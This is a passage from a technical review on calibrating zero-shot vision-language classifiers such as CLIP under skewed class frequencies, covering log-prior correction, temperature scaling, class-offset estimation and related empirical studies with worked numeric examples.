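Bayes' rule shows what uneven class frequencies require instead. If the scores are ideal, the log of the posterior odds between classes a and b is

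$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = s(x,t_a) - s(x,t_b) + \log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

The last term is the same for every image, so adding the log of each class's prior to its score can correct the error. Temperature scaling multiplies the gap between the scores but does not add a constant to it.

For the camera, the missing term is log(1/99) ≈ −4.60, so the gap of 2.94 should become −1.65 and the gap of −2.94 should become −7.54. Dividing by a positive T can't make 2.94 negative. A T of 0.39 would correct the second gap but raise the wrong probability of 0.95 to 0.9995. A very high T would lower that probability towards 0.5, but it would also raise the probability of "rare" for all the other pictures towards 0.5.

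Fitting the temperature T on labelled pictures from the camera itself would not help. At any T, the classifier gives every top label the same confidence, and the log loss is lowest when that confidence equals the accuracy, which is 95%. The confidence is already 0.95, so the best T is 1, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

Godau and colleagues measured the same limitation in supervised neural networks on 30 medical image tasks. They started with a balanced development set and drew test sets in which the most common class was 1 to 10 times as frequent as the rarest. Class-wise error generally grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling alone did not prevent this. The error stayed near zero only when they also fitted a constant for each class and weighted the calibration examples to match the expected class frequencies. On the 24 tasks with two classes, this recalibration reduced the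 error rate by a quarter on average.

Adding a separate constant for each class can help even when the class frequencies stay the same. Alexandari and colleagues recalibrated a network that grades diabetic eye disease, using 1,500 labelled images from a collection in which 73% were healthy. On other images from the same collection, temperature scaling lowered the median log loss from 0.638 to 0.568, and adding one constant per class lowered it to 0.509. The ECE fell from 8.7% to 3.9% and then to 2.1%.

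Log loss and top-label ECE can rank calibration methods differently. With 2,000 calibration examples from CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues found that a method with a separate multiplier and constant for each class had a lower log loss than temperature scaling (0.276 against 0.292) but a slightly higher ECE (1.18% against 1.07%). Log loss better predicted how much a calibration method would help when they later adapted the classifier to new class frequencies. Someone who chose a method by top-label ECE alone could therefore reject the per-class constants that uneven classes require.

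Temperature scaling also preserves the order of the classes, so it cannot correct a wrong decision. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an extreme case outside image classification, in which a small classifier uses a video-language model's internal activity to estimate whether the model has enough evidence to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the classifier's ECE was 0.81 and its accuracy was 14% at the old decision threshold. A threshold chosen on the new data raised the accuracy to 87%, but choosing it required labels.

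### Measured calibration of zero-shot models

Some of the miscalibration in CLIP-style models comes from the scale of the scores, and a temperature corrects that part well. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, tested nine models on three image collections (SUN397, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) with several prompt templates. Seven used vision transformers, a common type of image encoder, and were trained on 400 million or 2 billion image–text pairs. Their average ECE ranged from 3.2% to 6.7%. The other two used an older type of encoder and were trained on only 12 or 15 million pairs, and their ECE was about 27%.

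Levine and colleagues then fitted one temperature per model on ImageNet and used it unchanged on the other collections. This reduced the ECE to between 1.4% and 3.1% for the transformers and to 6.2% and 7.6% for the other two models. Fitting the temperature on labels from the test task itself lowered the transformers' ECE to between 0.7% and 1.7%. The best temperatures in their plots were around 1.35 and 1.55, so the models had been too confident.

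Tu, Deng and colleagues reached a similar result with 35 models in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024). Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE to 0.05, and about 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit it. It also worked when the calibration images had different labels from the test images, or were photographs while the test images were sketches. These experiments changed the images and the label lists but did not test what happens when one class becomes much rarer.

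*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) warns against assuming that such models are generally well calibrated. It found that calibration depended heavily on the source and amount of training data, and that CLIP's reputation for good calibration came mainly from the versions trained on OpenAI's own dataset.

More recent figures come from papers that try to improve on zero-shot CLIP and report its calibration as a baseline. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* tested CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder on eleven datasets and four variants of ImageNet. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, used the same encoder and eleven datasets but split each dataset's classes into two groups and tested each group separately. Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical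 Vision-Language Models*, tested four models specialised for medical images on X-rays and tissue samples.

| Source | Zero-shot model | Test data | Top-label ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Eleven collections | 4.27% on average (1.96% to 8.23%) |
| *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Four ImageNet variants | 4.97% on average (3.14% to 8.33%) |
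| Sharifdeen and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Eleven collections, first group of classes | 3.58% on average |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Eleven collections, second group of classes | 4.43% on average |
| Basu and colleagues | Four medical models | Five medical collections | 4.20% to 29.49% |

The averages for CLIP are close to the 4.33% that Liang and colleagues reported, but the ECE varies widely between and within collections. Of the eleven collections, ImageNet has the lowest ECE and DTD, a set of textures, has the highest. On Caltech101, the ECE is 6.49% for one group of classes and 1.55% for the other, so the ECE for a whole collection may not apply to a subset of its labels.

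The medical models can be overconfident or underconfident. On a set of chest X-rays for detecting COVID, BioMedCLIP was right 84% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, while MedCLIP was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 50%. The best recalibration method also varies between medical collections. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven methods by ECE on one collection and again on others of the same kind. The average rank correlation across 30 such comparisons was −0.06, so a good result on one collection did not predict a good result on another. Those collections differ in equipment and patients as well as in how common each disease is, so the result cannot be attributed to class frequencies alone.

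### What these figures imply for uneven classes

Most of the general-purpose collections are balanced or close to it. On balanced data, a model with ideal scores would have an ECE of zero, so CLIP's 4% mostly reflects how far its scores are from ideal. That figure doesn't limit the error in a skewed population. In the camera example, the class-wise error rose from 0 to 0.093 without any change to the model.

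Caltech101, where the most common class is 49 times as common as the rarest, is a partial exception. CLIP's ECE on this dataset is 5.07%, and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* reports that CLIP is underconfident at most confidence levels. Uneven frequencies could contribute to this, because predictions of a common class are right more often than the softmax implies. But a logit scale that is too low for these images would also make CLIP underconfident, and an ECE that pools all classes cannot distinguish the two causes.

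Caltech101 is also an easy dataset, on which CLIP is right 93% of the time, and the prior matters less when the evidence is strong. If one of two classes is 49 times as common as the other, a predicted probability of 0.95 for the rarer class should be corrected to 0.28, but a prediction of 0.999 should only drop to 0.95. The same class ratio would do much more damage on a task with blurred pictures or similar-looking classes.

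A balanced test set can still help to estimate the error in a skewed population. The evaluator weights each image by the expected frequency of its class divided by that class's share of the test set, then uses these weights to compute the class-wise errors, log loss and average probabilities. Godau and colleagues did something similar by subsampling, and Jaspers and colleagues by resampling their endoscopy images. These methods all assume that the images within each class look the same in the test set as in use.

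Test sets also need many examples of the common class, because false alarms on that class determine how often a "rare" label is correct. Suppose a test of the camera classifier includes 100 pictures of the common species, and 5 are wrongly labeled "rare". The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if we know the classifier finds 95% of the rare pictures, anywhere from 8% to 37% of its "rare" labels could be correct in use. With 10,000 common pictures and 500 false alarms, that range narrows to between 15% and 17%.

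## Adding the log prior when the class frequencies are known

A user who knows how common each class is can correct a zero-shot classifier's probabilities by adding the log of each class's prior to its score, because an ideal contrastive score lacks only that term. The scores have to be in the right units first, and the correction improves decisions for some goals but worsens them for others.

### The procedure

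Bayes' rule multiplies each class's likelihood by its prior. For any one image, the exponential of an ideal score is proportional to that likelihood, so the posterior is the softmax of the score plus log π:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k \exp s(x, t_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \exp s(x, t_j)}$$

*A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) likewise defines zero-shot classification with a new prior over the chosen label set. In practice there are five steps:

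1. Multiply the cosine similarities by the model's logit scale.
2. If labelled images are available, fit a temperature T and divide the scores by it.
3. Add log π to each class's score.
4. Apply the softmax, which now gives the posterior.
5. Choose a label with a decision rule that suits the goal.

For the earlier photograph, the score for "dog" was 3 units higher than the score for "wolf", which gave "dog" a probability of 0.95. Suppose the photograph comes from a wolf reserve, where cameras record one dog for every 99 wolves. The log prior odds of "dog" are log(1/99) ≈ −4.60. Adding this to the score difference of 3 gives −1.60, so the probability of "dog" drops to 0.17.

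The prior has to cover every kind of image the classifier will receive. If a third of the reserve's pictures show no animal, the classifier needs the prompt "an empty forest" with a prior of one third.

For the second step, let ρ be the class frequencies in the labelled sample. The user chooses the T that minimises the log loss of the softmax of s/T + log ρ, then replaces log ρ with log π. If the sample is balanced, log ρ can be left out because it is the same for every class and doesn't change the softmax. Otherwise, leaving it out would make the temperature compensate for class frequencies, which it can't do properly.

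The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If the scores are twice too sharp, the real lead of "dog" is 1.5, and the correct probability is 0.04. Adding the log prior first and then dividing everything by 2 gives 0.31, because the division also halves the log prior.

Adding the log prior also lets temperature affect which label wins, which it can't do on its own. If "dog" leads "wolf" by 5.5 before the correction, it still wins by 0.9 afterwards, because the correction favors "wolf" by 4.6. But if the right temperature is 1.5, the lead before the correction is only 3.7, and "wolf" wins.

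The recalibration method of Godau and colleagues combines steps 2 and 3. It fits constants for each class on reweighted examples. These constants already include the effect of the prior, so adding log π would count it twice.

### Classifiers trained on labelled data need one more step

An ordinary supervised classifier learns the posterior for its training population, so its scores already contain the log of the training prior. The user has to subtract that before adding the new one:

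$$z_k^{\text{new}} = z_k - \log \pi_k^{\text{train}} + \log \pi_k$$

For two classes, *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) recovers the likelihood ratio by multiplying the classifier's odds for one class by the ratio of the other class to that class in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on one dog for every nine wolves gives a picture even odds of being a dog. The likelihood ratio is 9. In the reserve, where there are 99 wolves for every dog, the odds of "dog" are therefore 9 to 99, a probability of 8%. Without correcting for the training ratio, the probability would be 1%.

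An ideal contrastive score does not need the log caption frequency subtracted, because the training task has already divided that frequency out. In the earlier example, where "dog" was 300 times as common as "corgi" in the pretraining captions, the scores favoured "corgi" by 25 to 1. Subtracting the log frequencies would correct for them twice and raise those odds to 7,500 to 1.

Even for supervised classifiers, the formula holds only if the scores match the training posterior, a condition that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) adds that the prior a model has learned can differ from the class counts in its training data, and estimates this "effective" prior from the model's predictions.

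Small errors matter most when the classifier is nearly certain. If it gives 0.99 where 0.98 is right, the implied likelihood ratio doubles.

### Scores in the wrong units

The log prior is in natural-log units, unlike raw cosines. If a user adds −4.60 to the dog's cosine lead of 0.03 and applies the softmax, the probability of "dog" is 1.03%, almost exactly the prior of 1%. Every ordinary picture would get nearly the same probability. Even the largest possible cosine lead, 2, would give only 7%.

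The user can instead divide the log prior by the logit scale and add the result to the cosine. At a scale of 100, −4.60 becomes −0.046, so "dog" needs a cosine lead of more than 0.046 to rank first.

*Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) detects diseases in chest X-rays with a softmax over the unscaled cosines for prompts such as "atelectasis" (a collapsed part of the lung) and "no atelectasis". The resulting probabilities always lie between 0.12 and 0.88. This doesn't affect how the images rank for one disease, but a log prior would outweigh the evidence from the cosines. The model was not trained with a contrastive loss, so the scale can't be derived from the density-ratio argument, and a user would have to fit one on labelled images.

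The right multiplier varies between models. Many papers write CLIP's scale as 100, but *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists learned scales from 57.0 to 92.0 for 48 CLIP models trained on two smaller datasets. Using 100 for the model with 57.0 would make its scaled scores 1.75 times too large. A cosine lead of 0.03 would then give "dog" a probability of 0.17 in the reserve instead of 0.05.

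Software often stores the logarithm of the scale. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, writes the scale as exp(τ). If the scale is 100, the stored value is about 4.6, and multiplying the similarities by it without exponentiating first makes the scores about 22 times too small.

Users typically apply the same softmax over the classes with SigLIP (*BiCLIP*, 2026), but the temperature may need more care. On images of everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that SigLIP remained less well calibrated than two models trained with the softmax loss when all three used the same temperature.

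### Which goal the correction serves

Picking the class with the highest corrected score maximises overall accuracy, but it lowers recall (the share of a class's members that the classifier finds) on rare classes.

The earlier camera example had only two possible scores. More realistically, suppose the rare species' lead follows a bell curve with an average of 5.41 on its own pictures and −5.41 on those of the common species, with a standard deviation of 3.29 for both. With these numbers, the scores are ideal log likelihood ratios, and the uncorrected classifier again classifies 95% of each species' pictures correctly. The table shows the results for 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are of the rare species.

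| Goal | Lead needed to answer "rare" | Rare pictures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0 | 95 | 495 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.68 | 92 | 317 |
| Overall accuracy | 4.60 | 60 | 12 |

The full correction reduces errors from 500 to 52, but it misses 40 of the 100 rare pictures, so balanced accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. A researcher who reports only balanced accuracy would conclude that the correction had made the classifier worse.

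The user should leave log π out when the metric is balanced accuracy, because only the likelihoods count. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for the same metric, a supervised classifier has to subtract the log of its training prior and add nothing back.

For unequal costs, suppose that missing class k costs $c_k$ regardless of which wrong label the classifier picks. Choosing k avoids an expected loss of $c_k\, p(k \mid x)$, so the best choice is the class with the highest

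$$s(x, t_k) + \log \pi_k + \log c_k$$

If missing a rare picture is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost term cancels the prior, and the rule is the same as for balanced accuracy. When the cost also depends on which wrong label the classifier picks, the best choice is the label with the lowest expected loss, calculated from the corrected probabilities.

The weight given to each kind of error should affect the decision but not the reported probabilities. A biologist might reasonably look at a picture with a 5% chance of showing the rare species, but the classifier should still report that chance as 5%.

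Keeping the two apart also makes it easier to use the classifier on a new population. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on balanced development data did not carry over to data with other class frequencies. When they recalibrated for the new frequencies, picking the most probable class gave the best accuracy at every level of imbalance they tested.

### Partial correction

Some researchers multiply the log prior by a factor λ, often below one, and pick the class with the highest s + λ log π. Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, studied this for supervised classifiers, multiplying each posterior by the ratio of the target prior to the training prior, raised to the power λ. A λ of 0 leaves the classifier unchanged. A λ of 1 applies the full correction, which they proved optimal for a classifier that has learned the training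 posterior perfectly.

Real classifiers have not, so they chose λ on a validation set. Their training data were uneven and they wanted to treat classes equally, so their correction raised the scores of rare classes, the opposite of what adding log π does to CLIP's scores. They cite earlier work on labelling pixels in street scenes, where the full correction produced too many false detections of small classes.

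On iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 species, the correction lowered one network's error rate from 38.0% to 32.2%. On synthetic street scenes, a λ of 0.2 raised the average accuracy per class from 88.6% to 94.9%, while a measure that also penalises false detections stayed about the same (84.5% and 84.7%). The best λ was sometimes above one, as on one version of CIFAR-10, where it was 2.1.

This variation makes sense if λ mainly compensates for a wrong scale. Dividing every class's total by λ doesn't change which is highest, so s + λ log π picks the same label as s/λ + log π. Menon and colleagues observe the same about their version of the factor. For example, setting λ to 0.5 picks the same label as doubling the scores and adding the full log prior.

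CLIP models usually need a λ above one. The best temperatures Levine and colleagues found, around 1.35 and 1.55, correspond to the same values of λ. For such a model, a λ below one moves the decisions away from the most accurate rule if π is right.

A factor λ below one can still help if the assumed prior is more extreme than the real one, or if the user considers errors on rare classes worse than other errors. With two classes at 1 to 99, a λ of 0.5 has the same effect as applying the full correction and counting a missed rare case as √99 ≈ 10 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the softmax output is then no longer a posterior. For the dog in the wolf reserve, it would be 0.67 instead of the correct 0.17. Applying the full correction and weighting the errors explicitly when choosing a label gives the same decisions and keeps the probabilities usable.

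### Yes/no questions

The derivation so far assumes that exactly one listed class is right. A doctor may instead want to know whether an X-ray shows one particular disease. The posterior odds are then

$$\frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(\text{not } k \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid k)}{p(x \mid \text{not } k)} \times \frac{\pi_k}{1 - \pi_k}$$

The score for a single prompt doesn't give the likelihood ratio in this formula, because it also depends on p(x) and g(x), which cancel only when you compare the scores of several prompts for the same image. If an image scores 2 units higher than usual with every prompt, someone applying a threshold to one score would mistake the increase for evidence of the disease.

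One remedy is to pair each label's prompt with its negation. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* describes a model, trained on chest X-rays paired with radiology reports, that scores each image against both "consolidation" and "no consolidation". The difference between the two scores estimates the log likelihood ratio, and adding log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the frequency of consolidation, gives the log posterior odds.

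The negative prompt must describe images without the disease. Radiology reports routinely mention absent findings, but web captions rarely mention what is absent, so for a model trained on web captions, "no fox" is a poor description of a forest without foxes. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions about VOC2007 images, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negated.

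A general-purpose model needs a background estimate instead, built from prompts for what the other images show. If $u_j$ are those prompts and $w_j$ their shares among images without class k, the log posterior odds are

$$s(x, t_k) - \log \sum_j w_j \exp s(x, u_j) + \log \frac{\pi_k}{1 - \pi_k}$$

Suppose foxes appear in 1% of pictures, and of the rest, 90% show empty forest and 10% show deer. An image scores 28 for "fox", 26 for "an empty forest" and 24 for "a deer". The background term is 25.9, so the evidence for a fox is 2.1 units and the posterior is 7.6%. The usual softmax over the three prompts gives the same result with priors of 1%, 89.1% and 9.9%. The estimate depends on the prompts covering everything that appears in the pictures, so a badger would need its own prompt.

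SigLIP's yes/no output also needs correcting, because it already contains a prior, the low rate of matches in its training batches. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced SigLIP, starts the learned bias at −10 so that training begins close to that rate. Adding log π to SigLIP's output without removing the bias would therefore count two priors.

### Several labels at once

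When an image can have several labels, their priors don't have to add up to one, and the presence of one label can change the probability of another. For example, a picture that contains a knife is more likely than most to contain a fork.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors*, built a correction on this. For each image, they take CLIP's top label as an anchor, a, provided its softmax probability is above 0.5. They then change the score of every other label k to

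$$s_k + \log P(k \mid a) - \log P(k)$$

If forks appeared in 5% of all images and in 40% of those with a knife, the method would add log 8 ≈ 2.1 to the "fork" score of an image whose anchor is "knife". It needs no labels, because it estimates both probabilities from running totals of CLIP's outputs on earlier test images.

Across five test sets, the correction raised mean average precision from 62.61 to 71.79 with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and from 57.31 to 69.22 with the older RN50. Mean average precision measures how well each label's scores rank images that have the label above images that don't. The strongest competing method with ViT-B/16 reached 69.24. The table also gives the ViT-B/16 results when the anchor was confident but wrong.

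| Test set | CLIP | Corrected | CLIP, wrong anchor | Corrected, wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO2014 | 54.42 | 65.47 | 22.35 | 23.83 |
| COCO2017 | 54.13 | 64.92 | 26.91 | 27.98 |
| VOC2007 | 79.58 | 88.41 | 24.94 | 21.19 |
| VOC2012 | 79.25 | 87.37 | 23.91 | 20.41 |
| NUSWIDE | 45.65 | 52.78 | 12.65 | 13.20 |

A wrong anchor lowered the results on the two VOC sets. Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that VOC has only 20 quite different classes, so a wrong anchor often suggests the wrong kind of scene. On COCO, a wrong anchor can still suggest the right scene, as when a model mistakes an oven for a refrigerator in a kitchen. The correction also helped rare labels, raising the score for the least common third of labels on COCO2014 from 57.93 to 69.22.

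*SPARC* (Miller, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead uses prompts that combine several classes for the same task. It scored slightly higher on VOC2007 (88.70 against 88.41) but lower on NUSWIDE (47.30 against 52.78).

The formula subtracts log P(k) because Li, Zhou and colleagues assume that CLIP's scores already contain a class prior. This conflicts with the density-ratio derivation, in which an ideal score contains no prior, so only log P(k | a) should be added. Their results can't settle the question because average precision ranks images separately for each label, and adding the same constant to a label's score on every image doesn't change that ranking.

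### How much a wrong prior matters

Because the log prior odds are added to the evidence, any error in them passes unchanged into the log posterior odds. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the same relation as a multiplication of odds. If the assumed prior odds are twice what they should be, the posterior odds for every image will be too.

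The effect on the probability depends on the strength of the evidence. The table shows this for the wolf reserve, where the true share of dogs is 1%.

| Assumed share of dogs | Posterior, lead of 3 | Posterior, lead of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.976 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.17 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.29 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 50% (no correction) | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

Doubling or halving the prior odds changes a probability by at most 17 percentage points, and the change is largest when the posterior is near one half. Leaving the scores in the reserve uncorrected overstates the prior odds by a factor of 99, so even a rough estimate of the prior is much better than none.

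Godau and colleagues repeated their experiments with slightly wrong class frequencies, and their recalibrated models remained well calibrated. They tested only small errors, and the most common class was at most ten times as frequent as the rarest.

A user who knows only a range for the prior can compute the posterior at both ends. Suppose a ranger checks every picture with at least a 10% chance of showing a dog, and the share of dogs is between 0.5% and 2%. The picture with a lead of 9 needs checking in either case. The picture with a lead of 3 is below the threshold if the share is 0.5% and above it if the share is 2%, so a better estimate of the prior would help the ranger decide whether to check it. Similarly, Flores and colleagues point out that if the possible class frequencies are bounded, the model needs to be well calibrated only over the corresponding range of scores.

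A class with a prior of zero can never be predicted, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no similarity score can offset it. A class that has not appeared in the records yet should therefore get a small positive prior.

Errors in the scale are different because they grow with the evidence. If the scores are twice too sharp, a lead of 3 includes 1.5 units of false evidence, which has the same effect as a prior whose odds are 4.5 times too high. For a lead of 6, the factor is 20. A class offset, however, has the same effect as a wrong prior. If CLIP's scores for "dog" are 1 unit too high on every image, the posterior odds for "dog" are 2.7 times too high even when π is exact.

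## Removing a class bias that the model already carries

Trained CLIP models score some classes too high on every image and others too low. Subtracting these class offsets can improve accuracy even on a balanced test set, where adding the log prior changes nothing. Two well-known correction methods, GLA and Frolic, assume the offsets are the log frequencies of the classes in the pretraining data. This conflicts with the density-ratio derivation, in which those frequencies cancel out. The methods can still work because they estimate the offsets from the model's own predictions, and the estimate doesn't depend on what caused the offsets.

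### Two readings of the softmax

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (GLA), estimate the offsets from labelled images and then combine the corrected CLIP with a fine-tuned model. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting*, present Frolic, which needs only unlabelled images. Both groups treat CLIP's softmax output as the posterior in the pretraining population. If that is right, the user has to divide it by each class's pretraining frequency, as with an ordinary supervised classifier.

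The general correction has the same form on either reading:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(s(x,t_k) - \beta_k + \log \pi_k\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s(x,t_j) - \beta_j + \log \pi_j\right)}$$

Here β is the class offset in natural-log units. (Frolic's formulas use β for the pretraining frequency and subtract its logarithm.) The two readings differ in what β should be.

| | Density-ratio reading | Posterior reading |
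|---|---|---|
| Ideal score, apart from a constant for each image | log p(x \| k) | log p(x \| k) + log pretraining frequency |
| β for an ideal model | 0 for every class | log pretraining frequency |
| β for a real model | whatever error training left in | the same, plus that error |
| Can caption counts supply β? | No | Yes, approximately |
| Correction if the target has the pretraining frequencies | Add log π | None |

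"Dog" appeared in captions 300 times as often as "corgi". Under the posterior reading, the correction subtracts log 300 ≈ 5.7 from the lead of "dog", while under the density-ratio reading it subtracts nothing.

Neither paper derives the interpretation of the scores as a posterior from the contrastive loss. GLA's proofs assume that the pretraining posterior is proportional to the exponential of the scores. This interpretation is still in use, for example in the 2026 multi-label correction by Li, Zhou and colleagues.

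### Does CLIP favour common classes?

ImageNet is balanced and has 1,000 classes, so a model with ideal scores would give each class an average probability of 0.001. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16's highest class average was above 0.002 and its lowest was below 0.0005. The scores must therefore contain an offset or some other error, but its cause can't be identified from these averages alone.

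Zhu, Cui and colleagues report that the same model correctly classifies 78.0% of images from "head" classes, 69.8% from "medium" classes and 57.2% from "tail" classes. They sorted the classes into these groups by their own estimate of the offset rather than by frequency in the pretraining data, because nobody outside OpenAI can count the classes in CLIP's data. The tail classes have the lowest estimates, meaning that CLIP gives them too little probability, so low accuracy on them is unsurprising. The 21-point gap shows that CLIP treats classes unevenly, but it isn't independent evidence that rarity is the reason.

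In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted how often each class appears in public datasets by searching the captions for class names and their synonyms. For both CLIP models and supervised classifiers, they measured how strongly a class's frequency in the training data correlated with the number of ImageNet images the model assigns to that class, and with the model's accuracy on it. The table shows rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two orders are identical.

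| Training data | Predictions per class, supervised | Predictions per class, CLIP | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| LAIONet | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The supervised models choose a class more often if it was common in training, as the posterior reading implies. CLIP does this much less. Correlations between how common a class was in training and how often the model chose it were also weak in 41 public CLIP models, trained on between 12 million and 2.5 billion pairs. These results favour the density-ratio reading, although a correlation of 0.32 on LAIONet suggests that a real model's choices still depend somewhat on frequency.

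Wen and colleagues trace part of the difference to the training task. A supervised classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, while a CLIP batch of 1,024 ImageNet-Captions pairs contains only about 600 of them. When they gave the supervised classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its predictions depended far less on class frequency. They attribute this to the shorter list, which keeps most of the common classes from crowding out a rare one. The density-ratio derivation suggests that the way they sampled the subset also helped. They filled it by drawing common classes more often, so those classes appeared more often as wrong answers, and training lowered their scores.

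Even models trained on 400 million pairs or more depended more strongly on class frequency for bird species, flowers and satellite images than for ImageNet. Wen and colleagues suggest that such images are relatively rare on the web. Users with specialised images therefore have more reason to check for offsets.

### Offsets and poor recognition

A class can have low accuracy because its scores are too low on every image, or because the model's scores do not distinguish it from similar classes. Subtracting an offset corrects only the first problem.

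Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 pictures of dogs and 1,000 of wolves, and the right label's lead over the wrong one follows the bell curve from the camera example, with an average of 5.41 and a standard deviation of 3.29. The classifier then labels 95% of each animal correctly. If an offset lowers every "wolf" score by 3, the classifier labels only 77% of the wolves correctly, but 99.5% of the dogs. Adding 3 back to every "wolf" score restores both figures to 95%.

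Now suppose there is no offset but the animals are hard to tell apart, so the right label's lead averages only 1, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The classifier finds 76% of the wolves, almost the same as before, and 76% of the dogs. If we added 1 to every "wolf" score, it would find 92% of the wolves but only 50% of the dogs, and balanced accuracy would fall from 76% to 71%.

How often the classifier predicts each class helps distinguish the two problems. It predicts "wolf" for 773 of the 2,000 pictures in the case with the offset, and for 1,000 in the other case. In the table from Wen and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy depends on class frequency more strongly than its prediction counts do, so much of its weakness on rare classes is probably poor recognition, which no constant can fix.

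Rarity doesn't always lead to poor recognition either. In YFCC-15M, 29 of the ImageNet classes appear fewer than ten times, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset was right at least half the time on 12 of them. The search found "potter's wheel" and "Curly-coated Retriever" only once each, but the model's accuracy was 72% on the first and 6% on the second. The search may have missed some captions, but these figures also suggest that a rare object that looks like nothing else is easier to learn than one of many similar breeds.

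Wen and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on at least 400 million pairs tend to fail on classes that have a few very similar neighbours. Some ImageNet labels, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are nearly impossible to separate. *Logits DeConfusion with CLIP for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that each category has fixed patterns of confusion in CLIP's scores. If pictures of huskies raise the score for "wolf" but pictures of cats do not, the error depends on the image. Subtracting a constant from the "wolf" score would then remove too little for huskies and too much for cats.

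The wording of a label can also create an offset. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft variant that CLIP scores too low when the label omits the manufacturer. The paper notes that such a bias looks the same in the scores as a real difference in class frequency.

### Estimating the offset from labelled images

GLA offers two estimators. The first, from 2023, searches for the class distribution q that minimises the classification error of

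$$s(x, t_k) - \log q_k$$

on labelled images from the target domain. The images must be balanced, or log q would also absorb their class frequencies. Because the error rate changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly, the search uses a smooth substitute such as the log loss. It adjusts one number per class until the decisions are as good as possible, so it would find a useful offset whether that offset came from caption frequencies, awkward label names or imperfect training.

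Zhu, Cui and colleagues added the second estimator in an extended version of the paper. They compute a table P, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the average probability that CLIP gives to class i on images of class j. They then look for the distribution q that satisfies

$$q = Pq$$

The right-hand side is the average prediction over a population with class frequencies q. Solving the equation therefore gives the class frequencies at which CLIP's average probability for each class equals the class's true share. These frequencies are the model's implicit prior. If the scores are log likelihoods plus an offset β, the softmax is the exact posterior for class frequencies proportional to $e^{\beta}$. Posteriors average to the class frequencies, so q is then proportional to $e^{\beta}$.

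Suppose CLIP gives pictures of dogs an average probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf", and pictures of wolves 0.3 for "dog" and 0.7 for "wolf". The columns of P are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and the equation for dogs is

$$q_{\text{dog}} = 0.9\, q_{\text{dog}} + 0.3\,(1 - q_{\text{dog}})$$

The solution is 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "wolf". The model behaves as if dogs were three times as common as wolves, so the correction is to subtract log 3 ≈ 1.10 from the lead of "dog". A program can find the same solution by starting from equal frequencies and repeatedly multiplying by P, which gives 0.60, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72 for "dog" and eventually converges to 0.75.

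The first of those values, 0.60, is the average prediction on a balanced set. Some methods use this average directly as the estimate, which in this example would subtract only log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Zhu, Cui and colleagues show that this estimate is inconsistent, meaning it stays wrong no matter how many images the user has.

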